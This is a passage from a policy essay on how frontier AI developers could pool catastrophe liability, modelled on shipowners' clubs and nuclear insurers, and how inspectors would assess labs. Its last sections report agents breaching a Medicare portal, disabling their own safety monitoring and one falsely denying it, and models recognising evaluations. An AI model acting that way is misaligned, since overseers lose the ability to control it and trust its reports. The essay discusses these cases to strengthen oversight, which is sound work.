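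Trout's $2 billion minimum has the opposite problem of being small compared with the disasters the pool is meant to prevent. In the earlier example, four labs have $50 billion each, and a precaution costing $120 million a year cuts a lab's yearly chance of a $120 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. Checking that a lab takes the precaution costs $80 million a year. If the pool pays only $2 billion towards an accident, each member contributes $500 million, and a lab's precaution saves each of the other three an average of $1 million a year. Inspection would therefore save them $3 million a year in total, so they would not spend $80 million on it.

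Smaller catastrophes are presumably more common than $120 billion ones. But with each rival paying only $500 million, the precaution would have to cut the yearly chance of an accident by more than five percentage points to save the three rivals $80 million together. A mutual with $2 billion limits might still prevent accidents by employing good engineers, as American Nuclear Insurers does, but its members would have little money at stake in one another's conduct.

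The pool must also choose between naming the catastrophes it covers and covering any disaster above a certain size. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price dangers fairly well once they know to look for them, as they did with nuclear accidents and with pandemics in life insurance. Insurers were unprepared for the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures of the covid pandemic. A list of named catastrophes is easier to price but omits those nobody has thought of, and with a new technology these could cause the largest loss. A mutual can more easily use the wider definition because, as Skogh argued, members who divide a loss after it happens don't need to know its odds. Trout would keep the list but might require the insurer to search for new threats.

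### What has to happen before the pool pays

A trigger is the event that obliges an insurer to pay. A pool could adapt its trigger from California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The law uses this definition to set out what developers must plan for, so a pool would still have to settle who decides whether an event qualifies.

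Leaving that decision to officials has a poor precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims have a much easier case if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", because the operator then gives up several legal defences. The commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify because too little radiation had left the site. That reading of the rule was defensible, but it meant that the provision for serious accidents did not apply to the best-known accident in American nuclear power.

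The definition of a "single incident" could decide whether the pool pays at all. Suppose a flaw in one lab's model causes 10,000 customers to lose $5 million each over six months. If the pool treats this as one incident, the loss is $50 billion. If it treats it as 10,000 incidents, each loss is far below a $1 billion threshold and the pool pays nothing. The World Trade Center's leaseholders spent years in court over whether the two plane crashes counted as one insured event or two, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider stating in the contract what makes separate AI losses a single event. For a pool of developers, the obvious test is whether the losses come from the same flaw in the same model.

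Timing is harder to settle. Suppose a lab releases a model in 2027 and leaves the pool in 2029. In 2030 somebody uses the model to cause a disaster, and the victims sue in 2032. Shipowners' clubs go by the date of the accident, so the lab would have no cover. Doctors' mutuals mostly sell claims-made policies, which pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. The lab would have no cover under these either, unless it had bought the "tail" cover that retiring doctors buy for later claims.

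Insurers have good reason to like claims-made policies. Trout recalls that mid-twentieth-century policies, which covered anything that happened while they were in force, left insurers paying for asbestos decades later. By then, raising the premium or demanding a deductible could not influence the decisions that had caused the harm, and some of the firms responsible no longer existed.

Neither date works well for peer monitoring, because the members of 2027 were the ones who could have objected to the release, and they should expect to pay if it goes wrong. Charging them would keep the 2027 accounts open for years, and the pool could bill a lab for a rival's old model long after the lab had left. Shipowners face a milder version of this problem. An owner who leaves a club has to settle its share of the years still open, often with a final payment known as a release call. A pool could close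 each year's accounts after a fixed period, perhaps ten years. It should probably wait longer for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the developer has published, because nobody can recall those.

#### Harm that nobody legally owes

A liability pool pays only what its member owes under a court judgment or settlement, which would leave much of the harm from a disaster uncovered. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which an AI catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage but costs the economy several trillion dollars, because it sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after September 2001. American courts rarely award compensation for such indirect, purely financial losses, so a builder whose project stops because no insurer will cover it usually couldn't recover the loss from the lab responsible.

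Victims of more direct harm may also fail to prove which model was involved, or that the model contributed to the harm. Suppose courts would award only half of the damage in the $120 billion accident. The precaution would then be worth $120 million a year to the four labs together, which is what it costs, so there would be no net benefit from which to pay for inspections. The precaution would still be worth $240 million a year to society.

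Members can also reduce what they owe without preventing any harm. Trout gives the example of a firm that destroys records of its own negligence. Liability insurers also have an interest in reducing what is owed, and Trout notes that cyber insurers have sometimes found legal manoeuvres cheaper than prevention.

The choice between strict liability and negligence therefore affects what kind of safety work a pool would do. Under negligence, courts in practice decide whether a lab was careless largely by comparing it with the rest of the industry. A pool of all frontier developers would set much of the industry's practice itself. In the example, the precaution would cost the four labs a total of $480 million a year. They could save that money by leaving the precaution out of the pool's rules. If none of them took it, a court might well conclude that the lab that caused the loss had been as careful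 as the others, and the pool would owe nothing.

Trout concludes that a monopoly insurer under a negligence rule would bring the laggards up to the industry standard but have much less interest in raising that standard. The insurer might even oppose a member that wanted to raise it, because the other members would then look careless. Trout allows that such an insurer might still favour higher standards if the risk was very large or unstable. Courts also don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as careful enough. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners had fitted them. But a lab's lawyers would probably tell it that such rulings are unusual.

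Strict liability removes most of this problem. If a lab has to pay no matter how careful it was, it gains nothing from a low industry standard, so the pool can cut its costs only by having fewer accidents or by disputing what caused them. Membership also costs more under strict liability, and developers would presumably fight it. A pool under negligence is easier to start, but anyone judging a proposal for one should ask who sets the safety standard and whether the pool's members save money when the standard is low.

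### What commercial insurers will sell

Developers would not need to pool their money against AI catastrophes if insurers covered them cheaply. Insurers indicated to Trout that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit, so $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. By comparison, Trout says typical cyber policies cost 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and technology companies' cover for professional mistakes costs 0.3 to 3 percent.

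At a premium of 10 percent, an insurer breaks even, before expenses, if it has to pay the full amount once every ten years. It seems more likely that insurers are charging extra because they don't know how often disasters will happen than that they expect them that often, though some may. Even the $2 billion minimum is four times the $500 million beyond which Trout expects the supply to fail. At 6 percent, $120 billion of cover would cost $7.2 billion a year, if anybody sold it. These figures come from conversations in which no insurer was offering a contract, so they show little more than the scale of the problem.

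Ordinary losses have been easier to insure. Most existing policies don't mention AI, and Trout reports that brokers generally expect them to cover most AI losses so far, such as false statements by chatbots. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from some of their products, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, has written generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

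Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that they can't yet cover because one fault could hit too many customers at once, such as losses from the failure of an AI model provider. Such a failure could affect many customers because three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of deployments. If insurers take this advice, a business that loses money when a model fails will be uninsured for that loss and have a stronger reason to sue the lab. The liabilities that labs might bring to a pool would then grow.

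In the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors about the same gap (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warns that a single insurer, or even the entire insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Anthropic also admits that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

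Companies put almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over one they left out, so the warning isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it is consistent with what the insurers told Trout, and the company would have preferred to tell investors it was fully insured. The warning also makes it harder for a developer's management to claim later that it thought its insurance was enough.

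### How shipowners and reactor operators divide a large loss

The shipping and nuclear industries both divide large losses into layers, each paid by a different group. The shipping figures below are for the policy year that ended in February 2026, and the nuclear figures are the ones in force in 2026.

| Layer | Shipowners' clubs | US nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| First | The owner's own club pays up to $10 million | A commercial policy pays up to $500 million per site |
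| Shared by the industry | The twelve clubs share the part from $10 million to $100 million | Each operator pays up to $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5 percent more if needed |
| Outside money | Reinsurers cover the part from $100 million to $3.1 billion | None |
| Beyond that | An "overspill" call on all shipowners, up to a limit | The industry's liability ends at a little over $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do next |

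Suppose a ship brings down a bridge, as the *Dali* did in Baltimore in 2024, and its owner owes $1 billion. The owner pays a deductible and its club pays the rest of the first $10 million. The twelve clubs then share $90 million, and reinsurers pay nearly all of the other $900 million. (The clubs keep a small part of that layer through a reinsurer that they own.)

The rules for sharing losses between clubs include two incentives for care. In the upper half of the shared layer, from $50 million to $100 million, the club whose member caused the loss first bears 7.5 percent. The clubs then divide the rest by a formula based on tonnage, premiums and each club's past claims, so a club with careless members ends up paying more.

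Even so, the average club pays only about $7.5 million towards the shared part of a $1 billion claim, and it spreads that over many shipowners. Outsiders pay about 90 percent of the claim. The clubs have never had to make an overspill call. Shipping is therefore good evidence that competitors can share losses of up to $100 million, but much weaker evidence about losses that would threaten their survival. An AI pool could copy the layers, but it could not yet find reinsurers for the largest one. Catastrophe bonds or a government backstop might eventually cover it.

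The nuclear scheme relies more on the industry's own money. Suppose a reactor accident costs the public $5 billion. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million under the commercial policy. The owners of about 95 reactors pay the remaining $4.5 billion, or roughly $47 million per reactor. The operator at fault pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else.

This is close to equal sharing with 95 shares, so the scheme itself gives an operator almost no financial reason to avoid harming the public. Operators have other reasons to be careful, since an accident may destroy a reactor worth billions and federal inspectors can shut a plant down. A lab that causes a disaster might keep its data centres, its model and most of its customers, so an AI pool that divided losses this way would depend much more on inspection.

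However, the way operators pay is worth copying. The law limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so paying the $47 million would take two years, and paying the largest possible contribution would take about seven. A lab that could not pay $30 billion within a month might be able to pay $3 billion a year for ten years. Victims would have to wait for the money unless a bank lent against the labs' promises to pay. Banks would be less willing to do that if the accident had also made investors doubt the labs' future.

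The industry has never had to pay for this second layer. The commercial policy covered the claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, which came to about $71 million. So nobody knows whether nuclear operators would pay a large call without contesting it.

### Three ways to divide a $120 billion loss

The four labs could divide the loss from an accident equally. They could instead make the lab at fault pay a retention, for example the first $10 billion, and divide the rest equally. Or they could make that lab pay everything it has before the others pay anything. The table shows what each rule costs the labs after an accident and how much the precaution is then worth per year.

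| Rule | The lab at fault pays | Each other lab pays | Precaution's value to the lab that takes it | To each other lab | To the other three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $30 billion | $30 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $180 million |
| $10 billion retention | $37.5 billion | $27.5 billion | $75 million | $55 million | $165 million |
| The lab at fault pays all it has first | $50 billion | $23.3 billion | $100 million | $46.7 million | $140 million |

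The lab at fault pays a retention of $10 billion, and all four labs split the remaining $110 billion equally, at $27.5 billion each. The lab at fault therefore pays $37.5 billion in total, and 0.2 percent of that is $75 million.

Victims receive the full $120 billion under all of these rules, so the precaution is worth $240 million a year to the four labs together whichever rule they choose. The rule only changes how the incentive is divided among them. Each extra $1 billion that a lab retains makes its own precaution worth $1.5 million a year more to that lab and $0.5 million less to each of its rivals.

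The precaution costs $120 million, so no lab would take it voluntarily under any of these rules. The pool's penalties would have to add $60 million a year to a lab's incentive under equal shares, $45 million with the retention and $20 million if the lab has to pay everything first. The last rule therefore requires the smallest penalties from a board made up of rivals, and it still gives those rivals a $140 million incentive to act, more than the $80 million cost of an inspection.

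A pool can also set the retention by working backwards from the precautions it wants labs to take. If a precaution with the same effect cost only $90 million, a lab would take it without supervision as long as it had to pay at least $45 billion of the loss, which requires a retention of $20 billion.

#### Making the lab at fault pay first

The third rule is the main version of shared residual liability, which Friedman modelled on American state guaranty associations. When an insurer fails, these associations make the surviving insurers in its market pay its policyholders. Friedman calls the point at which the other developers start paying an exhaustion threshold. It works like a deductible equal to the value of the whole company. If commercial catastrophe cover became available, the threshold would rise, because the lab's insurer would pay before the other developers did.

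Friedman would impose this order of payment by statute, so developers could not escape it by declining to join a pool, but a pool could also write it into its contract. Either way, the others pay only after a court has held the first lab liable. Friedman acknowledges that the rule would do little if courts rarely found labs liable.

The rule gives the other labs too little reason to inspect when damages only slightly exceed the assets of the lab at fault. Suppose again that courts award $60 billion of the $120 billion. The lab at fault pays $50 billion and the other three split $10 billion, so its precaution is worth only $20 million a year to them together, and they would not pay $80 million to inspect it. If damages were $50 billion or less, they would have no financial interest in the precaution. With equal shares, the same $60 billion award would make the precaution worth $90 million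 a year to the other three, more than the inspection costs, but only $30 million to the lab itself, instead of $100 million.

This is a limited problem, because a lab that can pay for the whole accident has enough reason to be careful without pressure from its rivals, at least if it understands the danger. The problem is harder when an accident would cost somewhat more than the lab can pay, because the lab's own incentive is then too weak and its rivals still have little at stake.

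The rule also bankrupts the lab, and Friedman points out that the lab might have been close to an important safety advance. As one alternative, Friedman suggests setting the threshold at a percentage of what the lab can pay. At 80 percent, the lab in the example pays $40 billion, keeps $10 billion and stays in business. The precaution is then worth $80 million a year to that lab and about $53 million to each of the others.

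Friedman also suggests treating the others' contributions as loans. If the lab eventually repaid that extra $10 billion, it would bear the same loss as if it had paid everything at once, which would restore its full $100 million incentive. Its rivals would also have a reason to want it to survive and make money, which is unusual among competitors but might make them better inspectors.

Another of Friedman's options is to let a public authority decide in each case when the others must start paying. This would help with a lab that nobody could safely allow to fail. But a fixed percentage seems safer, because a lab that expects such treatment will take less care, and the largest labs have the best reason to expect it.

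#### Unequal labs

Real developers differ greatly in size and risk. Friedman would set each firm's share with a formula based on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose the formula assigns the other three labs three, two and one units of risk. They would then pay $35 billion, $23.3 billion and $11.7 billion of the $70 billion, so the largest of them would have the strongest reason to inspect the lab that might cause the accident.

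Friedman argues that such a formula would also reward safety, since a less risky firm would owe less when a rival failed, but this works only if the formula measures how careful each firm is. A lab that takes the $120 million precaution still has the same computers, models and revenue, so it would owe as much as before. The formula would discourage growth, which may be useful in a race, but it would not reward precautions. Friedman compares it with the way American banks are charged by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, whose formula also uses the ratings that government examiners give to many banks. An AI pool would need something similar.

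A uniform retention also causes problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, rather than the $50 billion each lab has in the example. On paper, it could pay for the whole $120 billion accident, so equal sharing would weaken its incentive to be careful as much as Alphabet's, and a $10 billion retention would restore very little of that incentive. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so in a crisis its suppliers might compete with the victims for its money. Equal sharing would probably still make the richest developers less careful.

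A better rule would set the retention as a share of what each member could pay after allowing for its other debts. At 80 percent, a lab that really had $131 billion available would pay about $105 billion of the accident, and its precaution would be worth $210 million to it, well above its cost. A start-up with $5 billion would pay $4 billion and leave $116 billion to the other members, who would want to inspect it very closely before letting it in.

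## Admitting and inspecting members

Existing clubs examine applicants before admitting them, so that careful members don't pay for reckless ones, and they keep checking members afterwards. The amount of work varies widely. A shipowners' club may send one experienced captain aboard for four hours, while the American nuclear industry sends about 20 people to a power station and spends five or six weeks on the job.

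### Ships: a certificate, then a second look

An owner who wants to join a shipowners' club needs a certificate from a classification society, a private company that checks hulls and machinery against technical rules. Under Gard's *Conditions of cover*, the rulebook of a large Norwegian club, the ship must keep its certificate while the club insures it. The owner must promptly tell the society about anything that might have damaged the ship, even a grounding on a soft seabed that left no visible mark, and must finish any repairs the society orders by its deadline. The owner must also let the club read the society's files. Britannia P&I's *P&I (Class 3)* has similar terms.

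Shipowners choose the classification societies that inspect their ships, and the societies compete for their business. An owner who thinks one society's repair list is too long can look for a more lenient society. To guard against this, the mutual insurer Gard approves the societies itself, and an owner who switches must tell Gard about any work the old society still required. AI developers also choose their outside evaluators, so a pool would need its own list of approved evaluators and a similar disclosure rule for developers who switch.

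Certificates are also unreliable. According to the UK P&I Club's *Ship Inspection*, a report to members on the years 1990 to 1994, the club's directors knew that some ships were breaking classification societies' rules or international conventions, often while carrying all the right papers. In 1985 the club began ordering condition surveys, in which an independent surveyor examines a ship and lists its defects. In 1990 it set up a team of experienced captains to visit members' ships at random.

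Clubs mostly use age to decide which joining ships to survey. West P&I's *Condition surveys* sets the threshold at 10 years. Steamship Mutual's *Condition Surveys and Risk Management* typically sets it at 10 for tankers and passenger ships and 12 for other ships. Age is a crude guide to a ship's condition, but it is easy to check. The UK P&I Club's *Condition Surveys* lists other triggers, including a claim that suggests poor maintenance, a bad report from a port authority, a change of classification society and six months out of service.

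The clubs that share their largest claims also agreed on common rules for what triggers a survey and the minimum it must cover, as the UK P&I Club announced in *Circular 2/06* (2006). This makes it harder for an owner to avoid a survey by changing clubs. Their common survey form, explained in the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Instructions to Surveyors for Completing the Survey Form* (2017), covers fourteen ship types and includes questions about the crew as well as the ship.

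The club always picks the surveyor. Dunbar (2025), in *Vessel Condition Surveys*, reports that some West of England members had started arranging their own follow-up surveys, particularly of hatch covers, and that the club would not accept them. At Gard, the owner normally pays for a survey on entry and the club pays for later ones, though it adds the cost to the member's loss record. The report belongs to the club, which usually sends the owner a copy. Another club may see it only if the owner applies to enter the ship there. West of England's survey form forbids disclosure to third parties without the club's permission. So even in the oldest mutuals, owners don't normally read reports on their rivals' ships. The managers read them and take the worst cases to the board.

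The UK club's random visits were less formal than its surveys. A captain spent about four hours aboard, discussed procedures and staffing with the ship's master, and then inspected the bridge, engine room, safety equipment and cargo spaces with a notebook of suggested questions. Apart from the conventions and the classification rules, the club set no specific standard and instead asked whether the captain would be prepared to sail on the ship. The first visits were to ships owned by the directors' companies, which presumably made it harder for other members to object. An AI pool could likewise inspect its board members' labs first.

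By the end of 1994 the captains had visited well over 2,000 of about 7,000 ships. In the first four years they found 91 percent entirely acceptable, though they had comments on 64 percent. The visits were most useful for deciding which ships to inspect more closely. When the club ordered a full survey after a bad visit, 56 percent of the ships needed work, compared with 8 percent of those surveyed before joining. These follow-ups were 11 percent of the 1,035 surveys but found 24 percent of the ships that needed work. The club was reporting on its own programme, but the figures support a light check of everyone followed by a thorough one where something looks wrong.

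### Inside an INPO evaluation

The nuclear industry inspects every plant thoroughly. INPO, the institute that nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island, was evaluating each of 66 sites every 24 months when the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) reported on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The commission described the procedure in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, because it wanted oil companies to set up something similar.

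The inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one evaluation. Nobody could come from the company under inspection.

The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent and two weeks on site. It watched operators deal with problems in a simulator and, where possible, saw the reactor start up or shut down. It also looked at how the staff handled maintenance, training and problems they had found themselves. The inspectors then spent a week writing the report and perhaps another week going over it with INPO's president. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

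INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50 percent got a 2, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. INPO sent its assessment to the site's managers and the company's chief executive, and the plant had to reply with a plan for fixing each problem. Each year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. INPO also posted useful lessons on a private website, without naming the plant.

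INPO has since changed some details. The Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial in which the full team spent a week on site and a week in Atlanta starting the report. A smaller group then returned to the plant to check the findings, which presumably gave the staff a chance to correct mistakes.

Twenty people working for five or six weeks is about two years of work for one person. INPO's budget for 2010, which also paid for training reviews and other services, was $99 million, or $1.5 million per site. The earlier example assumed that inspecting one lab would cost $80 million a year, more than fifty times as much. An AI inspection would certainly cost more than INPO's, because labs change their products every few months and a pool that matched its industry's salaries, as INPO does, would have to pay inspectors what AI labs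 pay. But $80 million may be too high. If a pool could inspect a lab for $20 million a year, inspection would pay for itself even with the $20 billion cap on payouts discussed earlier, because one lab's precaution would still be worth $30 million a year to the other three.

INPO's inspectors could judge management as well as equipment. Beginning in December 1984, they reported pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. Joseph Rees describes the case in his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

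Rees also reports that officials remembered each utility behaving like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. The utilities opened up to one another only after the accident frightened them all. They also mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility could let an engineer on loan from another company learn how its plant worked without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers and haven't yet had a comparable accident.

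### What the nuclear insurers check themselves

NEIL, the operators' mutual, relies partly on INPO. NEIL's staff can read INPO's grades at INPO's office at least once a year but don't get copies, and sites with top grades pay lower premiums. As of 2011, a member could in theory leave INPO if it showed NEIL that it would get equally good oversight some other way, but none had done so.

NEIL also has its own loss-prevention department, with staff and contract engineers, according to the rating agency AM Best. NEIL's standards mostly cover fire protection and machinery, because it pays for damaged plants and long shutdowns.

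American Nuclear Insurers, the commercial pool that covers harm to the public, looks for different problems. The subjects it lists for its engineers include protecting workers from radiation and the release of radioactive material from the site. *Engineering for Safety* describes the pool's inspections as independent of those by INPO and the federal regulator, though its engineers keep in touch with both to avoid repeating work. Trout, citing Gudgel's 2022 dissertation *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety*, notes that the pool shares its inspection reports and recommendations with the plants it insures.

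The pool also turns its engineers' assessments into an Engineering Rating Factor, which raises or lowers a site's premium. A site with one reactor pays somewhat more than $1 million a year on average, so a 20 percent change would be worth only around $250,000, which a large reactor earns in several hours. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* confirms that the pool has a monopoly on nuclear liability insurance. The engineers probably get more of their influence from that monopoly than from the rating factor, because an operator that dislikes its inspectors can't switch to a more lenient insurer.

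*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) finds that insurance premiums are related to key measures of nuclear safety. This suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from less safe ones, but premiums based partly on safety measures would be related to them even if insurers could not.

Both insurers inspect for the losses they would have to pay, and an AI pool's inspectors should do the same.

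### Why a doctor's claims record predicts so little

Doctors' mutuals rely much more on the application form. Underwriters ask about the applicant's specialty, location, procedures, training, past claims and any disciplinary action. Specialty matters a great deal. *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* (Jena and colleagues, 2011) found that, among about 41,000 doctors covered by one large insurer, 19 percent of neurosurgeons and less than 3 percent of psychiatrists faced a claim each year.

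An individual doctor's record is a weaker guide because successful claims are rare. In a given year, only 1.6 percent of the doctors in the study had a claim that led to a payment. If a careless doctor had twice that chance, they would still have a 72 percent chance of going ten years without a paid claim, compared with 85 percent for the average doctor. Claims are also a poor measure of carelessness because many patients hurt by negligence never sue, and 78 percent of the claims in the study ended without payment.

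Repeated malpractice claims help predict further claims. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, Studdert and colleagues (2016) found that about 1 percent of American doctors accounted for 32 percent of paid claims over ten years. A doctor with three paid claims was about three times as likely to have another as a doctor with one.

No AI developer will have three catastrophes on its record when it applies. In the earlier example, a lab that skips the precaution has a 0.5 percent chance of an accident each year, which gives it a 95 percent chance of ten years without one. A lab twice as dangerous has a 1 percent chance each year and a 90 percent chance of ten years without an accident. If the board initially thought an applicant was equally likely to be either kind, ten clean years should lower its estimate of the chance that the applicant is the more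 dangerous kind only from 50 to 49 percent.

A board would learn more from the AI equivalent of a medical specialty, such as whether a lab publishes its model weights, sells agents that act without supervision, or trains models that are unusually good at biology or hacking. This would help the board estimate how much damage the lab could do, but it would have to send inspectors to learn how careful the lab is.

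### What inspectors would need from an AI developer

If a fifth lab applies to the pool, the board should first check that the lab could pay its share of a loss. NEIL requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral so that they can pay if it calls for more money, which it has never had to do. A start-up without that rating would have to set aside cash or find a guarantor, perhaps one of its large investors.

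A safety questionnaire would not be enough. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. These results suggest that insurers are too easily reassured, although the surveys covered different people and slightly different topics, and most of those businesses use AI rather than build it.

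Inspectors would need to test each model both before and after its safety training. A model might give useful help with a biological weapon in 60 of 100 tests before safety training and in 2 of 100 afterwards. The lower number describes the risk from ordinary users, while the higher one is closer to the risk if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards. A lab that reports only the lower number leaves out the case in which the pool is most likely to pay.

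Inspectors would also need a list of the models the company uses internally, with the computers, code and accounts that each can reach. Labs often use a model internally before they sell it, and by release it may have had months of access to their most sensitive systems. An inspection just before release would come too late to prevent accidents during that period.

Incident logs should include near misses and the total amount of use. Suppose one lab records 19 incidents in a billion agent tasks and another records three in 10 million. The second lab looks better on a simple count, but its rate is about 16 times higher. Inspectors would also have to check that both labs define incidents the same way and look equally hard for them.

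To assess the security of model weights, inspectors could start with the five levels of protection defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which range from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand the most capable governments. Inspectors should also try to break in, or hire people who can, because a written security plan may be misleading.

They could test the monitoring of agents in a similar way. For example, they could have an agent attempt 50 forbidden actions, such as copying data to an outside server, and count how many the lab's monitors catch and how long the staff take to respond. This would say more about a lab's defences than a description of the monitoring software. (The actions would have to resemble what a misbehaving agent might really do, which nobody knows for certain.)

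### What developers let outsiders see in 2026

Outside reviewers already get some of this access, though only on terms the developer accepts. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

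If a lab passes inspection mainly because its models can't do much harm, the pool should treat that pass as temporary, because a stronger model removes the reason for it.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Another developer reading only the public version would have been too optimistic about that monitoring. This is only one case, but it's a good reason for a pool to insist on seeing the full evidence.

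The second review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had access to internal data for its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

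Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Those developers would be the pool's other members, so the redactions are reasonable and show fairly exactly what a pool would have to keep from its own board. METR's review also shows that an outsider can see such evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing it. But Anthropic chose to let METR in and decided what to remove. A pool's membership contract would have to give reviewers a right of entry and set the rules on redaction.

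By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If another lab had a similar flaw, a three-month delay would leave plenty of time for a second accident. A pool should require members to report serious incidents within days, and to report near misses too, much as Gard's members must report a grounding that did no visible damage.

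The 19 cases don't show that OpenAI is more dangerous than a developer that has published fewer, because OpenAI may just be more open. If a pool based its prices on published incidents, it would encourage members to publish less, so inspectors need the complete logs from everyone.

Even complete logs may be unreliable if agents can interfere with them. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Inspectors would want each lab to keep a copy of its logs that its agents can't change.

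### Keeping secrets from the other members

Oil companies raised the problem of trade secrets when the oil spill commission suggested a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary" and that the company shared its best practices. Michael Bromwich, who ran the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that could reveal their technical secrets to each other. Both could be right, because an inspector usually has to see how a process works to judge whether it is safe.

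The problem is worse for AI. An engineer from a rival who spent two weeks inside a lab could learn which training methods had worked and which had failed, and would take that knowledge back to work. A pool should therefore not copy INPO's practice of bringing in engineers from other members for a single evaluation. It would need permanent inspectors who work for none of the members, with a firewall between them and the board. The inspectors would give the full report to the inspected lab, but the board would get only a grade, the main reasons for it and a list of required changes.

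The inspectors would have to be skilled enough to argue with the labs' own engineers. INPO pays industry salaries, and a pool would have to do the same. It would also have to stop inspectors from joining a rival lab soon after an inspection, perhaps by paying them to wait a year. That would be expensive but worth it, because members might otherwise refuse to show inspectors anything.

This arrangement loses some of the expertise that makes peer monitoring attractive. A pool could recover part of it by asking each lab to submit tests for dangers it had found in its own models. The inspectors would run the tests on the other members' models without showing anyone the questions or the detailed results. A lab could then help check a rival without learning how the rival's model works, though a test may reveal something about the lab that wrote it.

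Removing names from lessons would also hide their source less well than it does at INPO. A nuclear operator who reads about a faulty valve has 66 possible sites to guess from. In a pool of four labs, each member would have only three other labs to consider, and the details would often identify the right one. The inspectors might have to share the fix without explaining what prompted it, which would protect the lab but make the lesson harder to understand.

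### Keeping up with new models

A two-year cycle of INPO-style evaluations would be far too slow. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete without help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times between evaluations, a 64-fold increase. A standard written for one evaluation might not cover the main danger by the next.

A list of events that trigger inspections, like the shipowners' list, is a better model for an AI pool than a fixed schedule. The pool could send inspectors when a lab finishes training a much more capable model, gives its agents access to new systems, changes evaluators or has a serious incident. Between inspections, it could run automated tests on every new version and send inspectors if the scores changed sharply. Trout and colleagues recommend regular performance tests and red teaming, in which testers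 deliberately try to make a system fail.

The pool could also write its standards in terms of results, as INPO tries to do. A standard such as "Detect and stop an agent that copies data without permission" will stay relevant longer than one naming a particular monitoring program. But broad standards depend on the judgment of the people applying them. The UK club could ask a captain whether a ship was fit to sail because captains had spent years at sea. Nobody has that much experience of running a frontier AI developer, so inspectors would disagree more often and labs would have better grounds for contesting their grades.

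Frequent testing doesn't help if models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. A model that can tell the difference might behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards.

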